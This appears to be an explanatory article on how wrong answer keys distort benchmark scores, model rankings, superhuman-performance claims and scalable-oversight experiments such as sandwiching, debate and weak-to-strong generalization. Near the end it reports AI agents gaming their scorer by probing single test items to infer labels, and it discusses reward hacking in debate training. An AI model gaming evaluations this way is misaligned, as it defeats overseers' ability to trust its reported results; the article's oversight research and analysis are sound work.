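A perfect score suggests that few, if any, answer keys are wrong. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a 100% score for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the corrected version in September 2026. Epoch AI withheld 20 of the original 48 private problems from OpenAI, so leaked solutions are unlikely to explain the model's answers to those.

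### Why rankings often survive

Subtracting one model's score from another's gives

gap in S = (1 − e) × gap in a + e × gap in m

If two models have the same match rate, wrong keys shrink the gap between them but can't reverse their order. When e is 10%, a five-point difference in accuracy becomes 4.5 points. FrontierMath is close to this case because its long answers keep every model's match rate low, which helps explain why the rankings on the corrected version were similar. On HLE, the models' scores on the faulty items before revision ranged from about 8% to 20%. Since those items made up about a quarter of the test, they could move one model relative to another by only about three points, and the stronger models mostly scored higher on them.

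The order reverses when the weaker model matches enough wrong keys to make up for its lower accuracy. Again with e at 10%:

| Model | Accuracy on sound items | Match rate | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 86.0% |
| B | 93% | 30% | 86.7% |

A less accurate model B can outscore model A if it matches the key's wrong answers more often, as it might after training on a leaked copy of the benchmark. If a fraction e of the key's answers are wrong, B's lead in match rate on those items must be more than (1 − e)/e times its shortfall in accuracy on the rest. That is nine times the shortfall when e is 10%, but only one and a half times when e is 40%, so rankings are easier to overturn when errors are more common.

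In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found both effects in image recognition. Correcting the labels of two test sets did not change the ranking of models. But larger models had reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and they scored lower than smaller ones on those images once the labels were corrected. If the share of originally mislabelled images in ImageNet rose by 6%, the small model ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

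Rankings changed much more on BIRD, a benchmark on which AI agents turn questions into database queries. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of one official subset. One question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the query in the answer key also counts kindergarten. Jin and colleagues then corrected a random sample of 100 questions from the larger development set and rescored 16 agents. Agents moved by as many as nine places. One called CHESS rose from seventh place to first as its score went from 62% to 81%.

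The small sample is probably not the main reason for these changes. The agents' ranking on the 100 uncorrected questions correlated at 0.85 with their ranking on the full set, but at only 0.32 with their ranking on the same questions after correction. At least one agent's score fell by 7% of its original value, which can happen when an agent matched more of the wrong keys than of the corrected ones. Agents tuned on BIRD's own examples may have learned its annotators' habits, including their repeated mistakes.

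### Carrying the audit's uncertainty into the score

Auditors usually check only a sample of keys, so e is an estimate. To correct a score, they solve the basic relation for a:

a = (S − me) / (1 − e)

Suppose auditors check 200 random items out of 1,000 and find 20 wrong keys. They would estimate e at 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or 2.1 percentage points. An error in e changes a by (S − m)/(1 − e)² times that error. In the opening example this factor is 0.81/0.81 = 1, so the audit contributes 2.1 points of uncertainty to a.

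The observed score also has ordinary sampling error, because another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. The standard error from sampling is √(0.86 × 0.14/1000), or 1.1 points, which becomes 1.2 after division by 1 − e. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(2.1² + 1.2²), or about 2.4 points. The corrected score is 95%, with a 95% range from about 90% to nearly 100%. If the auditors had known e exactly, the range would have been about half as wide. In this example, the audit adds more error than the sampling of questions until the auditors have checked about 600 items.

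The calculation also needs a value for m. When few keys are wrong, a rough guess is good enough, because raising m from 0 to 20% lowers the corrected score only from 95.6% to 93.3%. For a model that scores 50% on a benchmark with 40% wrong keys, the same change lowers it from 83% to 70%.

An AI auditor adds its own mistakes. *SALUS* (2026) tested an automated auditor on 200 BIRD tasks that people had checked. It flagged 91% of the faulty tasks and 11% of the sound ones. The share of tasks it flags is therefore

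flagged share = 0.91e + 0.11(1 − e)

This has the same form as the relation for S, and statisticians have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Solving it for e gave an error rate of 39%, with a 95% range of 33% to 45%. An agent with an observed score of 50% and a match rate of 10% would have a corrected score of 76%, but the uncertainty in e alone would give a range of 70% to 83%. BIRD's development set has 1,534 questions, so sampling error would add only about four points either way.

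The method fails when an auditor flags sound and faulty items at nearly the same rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable and its range can widen sharply. If the two rates were 60% and 50%, a one-point error in the flagged share would change the estimate of e by ten points.

Simple error formulas can also give ranges that include impossible values, such as a corrected score above 100%. Statisticians can instead simulate the audit. For a similar correction, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) redrew the data and the AI judge's error rates 10,000 times, recalculated the result each time and took the middle 95% of the results. It set negative estimates to zero.

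Auditors can avoid guessing m by marking a sample of the model's answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes dividing the answers into groups by the model's stated confidence, checking a random sample from each group and weighting the results by group size. The estimate is valid even if the confidence figures are badly wrong, because its validity depends only on the random sampling. The same method works if the items are grouped by whether the model agrees with the key.

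### Who is misled, and in which direction

Rearranging the basic relation shows how far wrong keys lower a score:

a − S = e(a − m)

The faulty key lowers the score by nine points in the opening example. Among models with the same match rate, more accurate models lose more points.

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores at least 90% on a test of dangerous chemistry. A model with 95% accuracy that scores 86% because of errors in the key would be released without safeguards. The developer could avoid this by comparing the threshold with S/(1 − e), where S is the score and e is the key's error rate. This is the highest accuracy consistent with the score, about 96% here. If e could be as high as 15%, the developer can't rule out that the model would answer practically every question correctly.

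The ceiling can also make progress appear to stall. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported scores of 50.0%, 51.7% and 52.4% for three of its models on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3. Only about 57% of those problems were free of the errors that Epoch AI later found, so models close to the ceiling could appear to be stuck halfway.

Memorised answers and lenient graders push scores up. On the chemistry test, an inflated score might lead the developer to add safeguards that the model doesn't need, which is the safer mistake. For a hospital choosing a diagnostic model, an inflated score is more dangerous than one that is too low.

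The direction of the distortion also changes when a high score means that a model is safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports how well models handle requests about violence and other illegal activity, where higher scores are better. A lenient grader would make an unsafe model look acceptable. OpenAI also warns against comparing these scores directly with those in its older reports, because its graders and datasets change.

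### FrontierMath before and after

The record scores on the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath came from different systems, but at least two models have published scores on both. Epoch AI corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of those in Tier 4. If models never got credit on those problems, dividing the original score by 1 − e, where e is the share of problems corrected or removed, should give the corrected score.

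| Model | Tier | Original score | Predicted | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 50% | 87% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 38% | 61% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 35% | 57% | 73% |

GPT-5.4 Pro's original scores are from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and its corrected scores are from The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results. The predictions are close. The five-point error on Tiers 1 to 3 would disappear if the model had received credit on about 6% of the faulty problems. The error could also be due to chance, or the repaired problems could be slightly harder than the rest.

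The prediction for GPT-5.5 is 15 points too low. OpenAI reported the model's original score, which amounts to 17 of 48 problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) takes the corrected score from another leaderboard, and it amounts to 29 or 30 of 41. At most 12 of the 41 problems were repaired, so the repairs could explain the whole rise only if the model solved nearly all of those. It probably also solved some unchanged problems that it had missed before, perhaps because the testers used different settings or because its answers vary between runs.

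Test settings can change a score considerably. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models produce ten times as much text on each problem because they had been running out of room. It also marked three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 answers wrong because of repeated connection failures, which lowered the model's score by up to six points.

The prediction also assumes that repaired items are as hard as the others. On HLE, GPT-5.2's scores imply that it got about 40% of the unchanged items right, but it got 52.5% of the items that Zhai and colleagues had changed. Its overall score therefore rose to 43.3%, rather than the 40% the formula would have predicted. HLE's filter may explain the difference, since an easy question could pass it if the key was wrong. A revision that makes a question clearer can also make it easier.

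Finally, the formula assumes that the grader applies the key correctly. Ballon and colleagues had two automated graders mark five models on 4,181 olympiad problems. The models' ranking depended on the grader, and Gemini 3 Pro came first with only one of them. Mathematicians reviewed 100 of the graders' disagreements over GPT-5's answers and attributed 14 to the dataset, including 11 to wrong or incomplete keys. In almost all the others, the older grader was wrong, usually because it misjudged whether two differently written answers were equivalent.

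## Can an expert-written key show that a model is better than the experts?

A benchmark score is superhuman if it is higher than the scores of human experts on the same items. People who go on to call the model itself superhuman may mean any of these:

- It beats typical experts working under the test's conditions, including any time limit.
- It beats the best available expert, who has as much time and help as he or she wants.
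- It is right about something that the profession has wrong.

An expert-written key can show that a model beats typical experts if typical experts took the same test. The key can be much more accurate than their answers, because a question's author may have worked on its topic for years, while the comparison group sees the question for the first time.

A key can show that a model beats the best available expert only if its answers are better than that expert can give. Such keys exist. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes and asks for the factors knows the answer even if they couldn't factor the product themselves. A pathologist who examines a tumour under a microscope may be able to identify it when the world's best diagnostician, who has only the symptoms, can't. But if the key is the best expert's opinion, that expert scores 100% by definition and no model can do better.

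No expert-written key can show by itself that a model is right where the whole profession is wrong. Suppose every specialist believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and it isn't. The keyed answer is "safe", so a model that answers "unsafe" is marked wrong, whether it has found real evidence or mixed up two drugs. An author with an unpublished result can write a key that most colleagues would dispute. A model that matches that key is right where most experts are wrong, but the author knew the answer first.

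### Who took the test

The experts' score, called a human baseline, can be very imprecise. *AgentClinic*, a benchmark in which models diagnose simulated patients by talking to them, took its baseline from three physicians, who averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points. The best model, Claude 3.5, scored 62.1%, plus or minus 3.3 points. The physicians' range is about 25% to 82%, so we can't tell from these figures which was better.

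The result also depends on how experienced the human experts are. In a study described in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026), an AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists. If the researchers had recruited only the less experienced clinicians, they would have reported a superhuman score. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares an AI agent called MIRA with ten physicians in two groups. One group had four board-certified doctors with 7 to 11 years of practice. The other six ranged from a doctor who had only just passed the licensing exam to a specialist with 15 years of experience, so an average over all ten would be a poor measure of either beginners or specialists.

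Readers can judge a baseline only if the developer describes it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the testing conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. The developers supplied many of the details inconsistently, and a few details were missing from all three reports.

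When an answer key is wrong, a specialist who answers correctly loses the mark, just as a model does. The comparison between specialists and models is still fair if both match the key's wrong answers equally often, but they may not. Specialists who learned from the same textbook as the question's author may repeat the author's mistakes, and a model may have memorised the key.

The worst case for a claim of superhuman performance is a model that matches every wrong key and experts who match none. If the model leads by G and a share e of the keys are wrong, its lead in accuracy on the soundly keyed items is then

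(G − e) / (1 − e)

In any other case the lead is larger. A big enough gap can therefore show that the model is better even if the key has errors, provided that the model and the experts answered the same items or comparable samples of them.

### GPQA's experts

The usual comparison between experts and leading models on GPQA uses scores from different sets of questions. The experts' 65% comes from a wider pool than the 198-question Diamond subset, on which GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 96.3%.

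The specialists who checked GPQA have an inflated score on Diamond, because a question generally got into Diamond only if they had answered it correctly. A fair baseline requires people who had no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI recruited such a group of PhDs when it tested o1 in 2024, and they scored about 70%.

Astra leads that group by about 26 points. If 5% of Diamond's keys are wrong, Astra's lead on the items with correct keys is at least (26 − 5)/95, or 22 points. Even if 20% are wrong, the lead is at least 7.5 points. Wrong keys therefore can't explain Astra's advantage over typical PhDs. Memorised correct answers could explain part of it, because GPQA's questions have been public since 2023.

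GPQA doesn't show that Astra beats the best available expert. No single person is the best at biology, physics and chemistry, so the strongest human opponent would be a team. Each question would go to someone who works on that exact topic and has a day to work on it. For many questions that person would be someone like the question's author, whose answer is the key, so Astra couldn't score higher.

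### What MAI-DxO's doctors were up against

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model simulates a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and make a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the study also used 325 emergency department records, on which MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%.

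*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that the key for each journal case is the final diagnosis in the published article. These articles come from hospital conferences where a doctor reasons through a puzzling case before colleagues, and then someone presents the biopsy, culture or other result that settled it. The key is much stronger than a specialist's opinion because it usually rests on evidence that neither the doctors in the study nor MAI-DxO had at the start.

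It is also strong because of how the journal chooses its cases. A patient whose illness nobody ever identified makes a poor teaching case, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases where the profession is most likely to be wrong.

Emergency department records usually provide a weaker key, because the only diagnosis available may be the treating doctors' own. MIRA's key has this weakness, since it consists of the primary diagnoses coded in hospital records. If the hospital missed a disease and MIRA found it, MIRA's answer would count as a mistake.

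The simulation also assumes that the published diagnosis is correct. In the 2025 version, a language model called the Gatekeeper had the whole case file, including the diagnosis, and answered requests for information. At first it replied "Not Available" when someone ordered a test that the article didn't mention. This gave away which lines of inquiry were wrong, so the researchers had it invent a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged only eight as potentially problematic and found none that leaked the diagnosis. But if the published diagnosis was wrong and a doctor ordered the test that would have exposed the mistake, the Gatekeeper would probably have invented a result that fitted the wrong diagnosis.

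Another model graded the final diagnoses from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 meant that treatment would be largely the same as for the published diagnosis, and counted as correct. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly. Grading mistakes at this rate could move a score by a few points, but they couldn't account for a 47-point gap.

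The choice of physicians matters more. The 2025 baseline came from 21 generalists in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked through a text chat, without reference materials, and spent about 12 minutes on each case. They got 20% right on average, and the best got 41%. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, while MAI-DxO's headline scores covered all 304. This difference probably didn't favor the AI, because AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56.

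In the *Science* study, access to references raised the physicians' score from 22% to 36%, which shows how much a baseline can depend on the rules. Referral to a specialist might have raised it further. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that generalists might refer such patients, and ask whether the right comparison is one doctor or a hospital-like team. The journal's articles usually print the diagnosis that the doctor at the conference reached before hearing the answer, which could serve as a specialist baseline. However, that doctor studies the whole case, while MAI-DxO starts with two or three sentences and has to ask for the rest. A fair comparison would give both the same information.

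Case selection also limits the result. The journal chooses cases for their difficulty and teaching value, and none of the patients are healthy or have a benign condition. This puts a doctor who thinks of common illnesses first, which is sensible in a clinic, at a disadvantage. A system that leans towards rare diseases could do well on these cases but order needless biopsies elsewhere, and the benchmark can't measure those false alarms. The gap is smaller, at about 34 points, on the emergency cases, which are more typical.

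Even if a fifth of the journal's diagnoses were wrong, MAI-DxO would still be at least 34 points ahead on the rest, according to the bound. The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO beats generalists who work alone, by text, on difficult cases. It doesn't test whether MAI-DxO beats the best specialists, and its key can't be used to find cases where the hospital was wrong.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, according to EconoTimes. When the two differ, the researchers will need later test results or follow-up to tell which assessment was right.

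### Testing the model against the key

A similar comparison can show whether a model is more accurate than the key that grades it. Suppose a model and a key disagree on 100 of 1,000 items. Additional experts, called adjudicators, decide the disputed items, siding with the model on 60, the key on 25 and neither on 15.

| | Items | Model right | Key right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 900 | x | x |
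| Adjudicators side with the model | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Adjudicators side with the key | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Adjudicators side with neither | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody has checked the 900 shared answers, so x is unknown. But it is the same for both, because two identical answers are either both right or both wrong, and it cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other:

(x + 60)/1000 − (x + 25)/1000 = 35/1000

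The model is 3.5 points more accurate than the key. If all 900 shared answers are right, the model's accuracy is 96% and the key's is 92.5%. If 100 of them are wrong, they are 86% and 82.5%. Reviewing only the questions where the model and the key disagree makes the model's corrected score too high, as in discrepant analysis, but it doesn't bias the 3.5-point difference, because shared errors lower both accuracies equally.

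Chance is an unlikely explanation for the model's lead. If each decided dispute were equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 60 to 25 would occur less than once in 4,000 trials. With another 1,000 questions of the same kind, the lead would probably fall between about 1.7 and 5.3 points.

The calculation assumes that the adjudicators are right, or that their mistakes cancel out. If they misjudge one in ten of the items where the model is right and one in ten of those where the key is right, the observed lead of 35 items is too small, and the true lead would be 35/0.8, or about 44. Mistakes that mostly favor one side are more serious because they can reverse the result. If 18 of the 60 verdicts for the model should have gone to the key, the key leads by 43 to 42.

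AI adjudicators can make mistakes of this kind. In the hand-checked cases from *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, the key beat the model 45 to 37. If we count every case where the AI judges rejected the key as a win for the model, the model leads 47 to 35.

The adjudicators also need to see every disagreement, or a random sample of them. In Yue and Vance's audit of MMLU, the models' shared answer beat the key 61 to 0, but the audit covered only questions on which all twelve models gave the same answer. Each model also differs from the key on other questions and may be wrong on many of them, so the result doesn't show that any particular model is more accurate than MMLU's key.

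On a nearly solved benchmark, a model and the key may disagree on too few items to test which is more accurate. Astra differs from GPQA Diamond's key on about seven items. If adjudicators sided with Astra on six and with the key on one, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight. They would have to side with Astra on all seven for the result to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

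A model that wins this comparison has outdone the people who wrote and reviewed the key, but not necessarily their profession, since the adjudicators belong to it and could recognise the right answer. Showing that a model was right where the profession was wrong requires evidence that doesn't depend on expert opinion, such as a computer-checked proof, a new measurement or a patient's later outcome.

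The same arithmetic can compare a model with the best available expert. The organiser replaces the key with that expert's answers and has others adjudicate the questions on which the model and the expert disagree. This requires no answer key, but the adjudicators may have to decide questions that the best expert got wrong.

### Estimating accuracy when nobody can adjudicate

When no adjudicator knows enough to settle the disputes, statisticians can still estimate how accurate several raters are from how often they agree. They call this latent class analysis because the true answer is a hidden, or latent, class.

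Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979. Their example was a set of 45 patients whose fitness for an anaesthetic five anaesthetists had rated on a four-point scale, with no record of the right ratings. The method works in steps:

1. Guess the true answer for each patient from the raters' votes.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.
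3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to the raters who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

A simpler case shows why this is possible. Suppose a key, a model and a specialist each label the same scientific claims as true or false. Each is equally accurate on true and false claims, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong:

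agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Let c = 2p − 1 for each rater, so that c is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The equation then becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = c₁c₂

Suppose the key and the model agree on 86% of the claims, the key and the specialist on 70%, and the model and the specialist on 72.5%. The three products are 0.72, 0.40 and 0.45. Multiplying the two products that involve the model and dividing by the other one leaves the square of the model's c:

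0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81

The model's c is therefore 0.9, so its accuracy is 95%. The same steps give 90% for the key and 75% for the specialist. The model is more accurate than the key, although nobody has established whether any of the claims is true.

The square root of 0.81 could also be −0.9, which would mean that the model is right only 5% of the time. The agreement rates fit equally well if all three raters are usually wrong, so the statistician has to assume that they are usually right. That assumption is doubtful for questions chosen because most people get them wrong. Adversarial filtering also distorts the agreement rates, because it removes questions on which the models agreed with the key.

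With only two raters, one group of cases doesn't contain enough information. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two groups can be enough, using two tuberculosis skin tests as an example. The six unknowns are each test's rates of missed infections and false alarms, and each group's share of infected people. In each group, there are four possible combinations of test results. Their shares must add up to 100%, so each group provides three independent numbers, and two groups provide the six needed to match the unknowns.

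This method works only if the groups have different infection rates and each test has the same error rates in both groups. An auditor could apply it to two batches of claims, one with a higher share of true claims, using a key and a model as the tests. But if one batch is also harder, the error rates will differ between batches and the estimates will be wrong.

The standard forms of both methods also require the raters' errors to be independent given the truth. Among false claims, for example, one rater must be no more likely to call a claim true when another rater has done so. Related models violate this assumption because they tend to make the same mistakes.

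Replace the specialist in the example with a second model. Suppose the key is 90% accurate and each model is 80% accurate, but the models share most of their mistakes and agree with each other on 92% of the claims. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only 68%. Each model agrees with the key on 74%. The same calculation now gives these results:

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
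|---|---|---|
| Key | 90% | 76% |
| Each model | 80% | 96% |

The method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it counts the models' shared mistakes as correct and the key's conflicting answers as wrong. The error can also favor the key. If the specialist had learned the same wrong rule as the key's author, the calculation would overestimate the accuracy of the specialist and the key and underestimate the model's. Even unrelated raters can violate the assumption that errors are independent, because they tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions.

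Statisticians can add terms for shared mistakes to the calculation, but they may not be able to tell from the data which terms are right. Albert and Dodd found in 2004 that different assumptions about how errors in medical tests are related could fit the same results almost equally well and still give very different error rates. An auditor can avoid this problem by finding the true answers to a random sample of the items and counting how often the raters are wrong on the same items. Adding a rater that fails for different reasons, such as a laboratory measurement, also helps.

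## What do faulty keys do to claims about scalable oversight?

Researchers test scalable oversight methods such as having a less knowledgeable supervisor listen to two copies of a model argue. The researchers check the supervisor's answers against a key the supervisor can't see, so the reliability of any conclusion about the method depends on the accuracy of the key.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the standard test in the 2021 forum post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. It is called sandwiching because researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get good medical advice from a language model trained on both sound research and plenty of misinformation. They can't consult doctors or the medical literature. Doctors take part only at the end,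 to judge the advice.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler version that used answer keys instead of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. They had five minutes per question, too little time to read a QuALITY story of about 5,000 words. In one condition, they could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

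| Share of answers matching the key | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either did alone. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain the 18-point gain over people alone on MMLU, where a later expert review found errors in about 6.5% of questions. Even if people with the model matched every wrong key and people alone matched none, the gain on the sound questions would still be more than 12 points. The small scale is a bigger worry, since each result comes from four people and 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth person from each group for doing too well without help.

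Wrong keys matter more for the same paper's warning that the method isn't ready for high-stakes use. Bowman and colleagues base this warning on 84 MMLU questions where the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of the answers matched the key. If 6.5% of those 84 keys were wrong, the errors could explain about five of the 16 mismatches.

Participants also saw the keyed answer after each question so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Anyone who got the right answer from the model on an item with a wrong key would have wrongly learned that a good approach had failed.

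### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI models argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave debaters QuALITY stories that the judges couldn't see, and let them show the judges verified quotations. For comparison, the judges also questioned a single model arguing for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, a setup called consultancy.

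| Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The keys in this experiment are about as reliable as keys get, and anyone who doubts one can check it against the story. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous.

Later in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on harder material in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine tasks, including GPQA and MMLU, with 128 questions from each and AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but that is a low bar because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering the question themselves.

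The team also let the consultant argue for whichever answer it chose. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. In debate, they were much better at noticing when the model had chosen the wrong answer.

To make two-option questions from GPQA, Kenton and colleagues kept the keyed answer and added one of the other three options at random. If the key is wrong and the right answer is among those three, it has only a one-in-three chance of appearing. In the other two-thirds of cases, the debaters argue for two wrong answers, and the judge is marked correct for choosing the one the question's author believed was right.

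### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They hoped the student would use what it had already learned to do better than its supervisor. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to show the best it could do, which they called the ceiling.

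Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is a score on the same test. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

When a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 trained GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap, or nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. On chess puzzles, the share recovered could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. It was only about 10% for predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer.

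Wrong keys affect all three scores in the PGR, and the effects often cancel. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling models correctly answer 60%, 75% and 90% of the items with correct keys, so that the PGR is 15/30, or 0.50. If 10% of the keys are wrong and no model's answer matches a wrong key, the scores fall to 54%, 67.5% and 81%, but the PGR is 13.5/27, which is still 0.50.

If the models match 60%, 40% and 10% of the wrong keys, they gain 6, 4 and 1 points. The scores become 60%, 71.5% and 82%, and the PGR is 11.5/22, or 0.52. The PGR changes little because the student's match rate, like its accuracy, is roughly halfway between those of the other two models. Some other match rates distort the PGR more.

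| Situation | Wrong keys | Match rates: supervisor, student, ceiling | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model reproduces a wrong key | 10% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 |
| Weaker models share more of the authors' mistakes | 10% | 60%, 40%, 10% | 0.52 |
| The student copies the supervisor's mistakes | 10% | 60%, 60%, 10% | 0.61 |
| The ceiling model has learned the key's mistakes | 10% | 30%, 30%, 70% | 0.44 |
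| Weaker models share more mistakes, and more keys are wrong | 30% | 60%, 40%, 10% | 0.75 |

The third row could happen in practice, because Burns and colleagues found that students copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. If the supervisor shares a misconception with the question's author, the student gets credit for copying it. If 30% of the keys are wrong, this would raise the PGR to 1.75, and the student would appear to exceed the ceiling. The fourth row could happen whenever the training labels come from the same source as the test key. A student that avoided the source's mistakes then seems to have recovered less of the gap.

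### Newer experiments

Researchers now have trouble finding benchmarks that are hard enough for these tests and have keys they can trust. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most were too easy or "noisily labeled". They settled on programming problems, whose solutions software can test, and ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles with exact solutions.

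In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

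Developers would eventually like to use debate in training, with the judge's verdicts as the model's rewards. A model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as judge. They used the reference answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

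Peak accuracy was 72.6% when training with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate, in which a critic argued against each solution, and 77.3% with the reference answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the reference answers. Burns and colleagues would instead measure the gap from the judge's own accuracy on the problems, which was 66.7%. By that measure, debate recovered 76% of the gap and training with the judge alone recovered 56%.

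Wrong reference answers can also easily distort a gap of 4.7 points. If one point of the best run's lead came from learning the reference answers' mistakes, debate's share of the real gap would be about 57%. Competition answers are easier to verify than most, which limits this risk.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on both human and AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy didn't help. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

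The highest PGR comes from research that AI agents did. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with a weak one. On a test of judging which chat reply is better, two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system brought no significant improvement.

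The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some changed their prediction for a single test item and inferred its label from whether the PGR rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. An agent that cheats this way learns the wrong labels along with the right ones and gets credit for both, so even a PGR of 1 would not show that its answers were true.

None of these newer experiments uses GPQA, HLE or FrontierMath. The evidence for debate is better in late 2026 than it was in 2024, particularly for human judges and for judges with a strong critic. But it comes from tests on programs, puzzles, competition mathematics and facts the researchers already knew.

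### When the judge is right and the key is wrong

In a debate about HLE's ampule question, one debater might defend the keyed answer, one hour, while the other quotes the pharmacopeia chapter to show that staff must use the ampule immediately. A careful judge would side with the second debater. Experimenters who score by the key would then record that the debate misled the judge, whereas they would have recorded a success if the judge had trusted the first debater.

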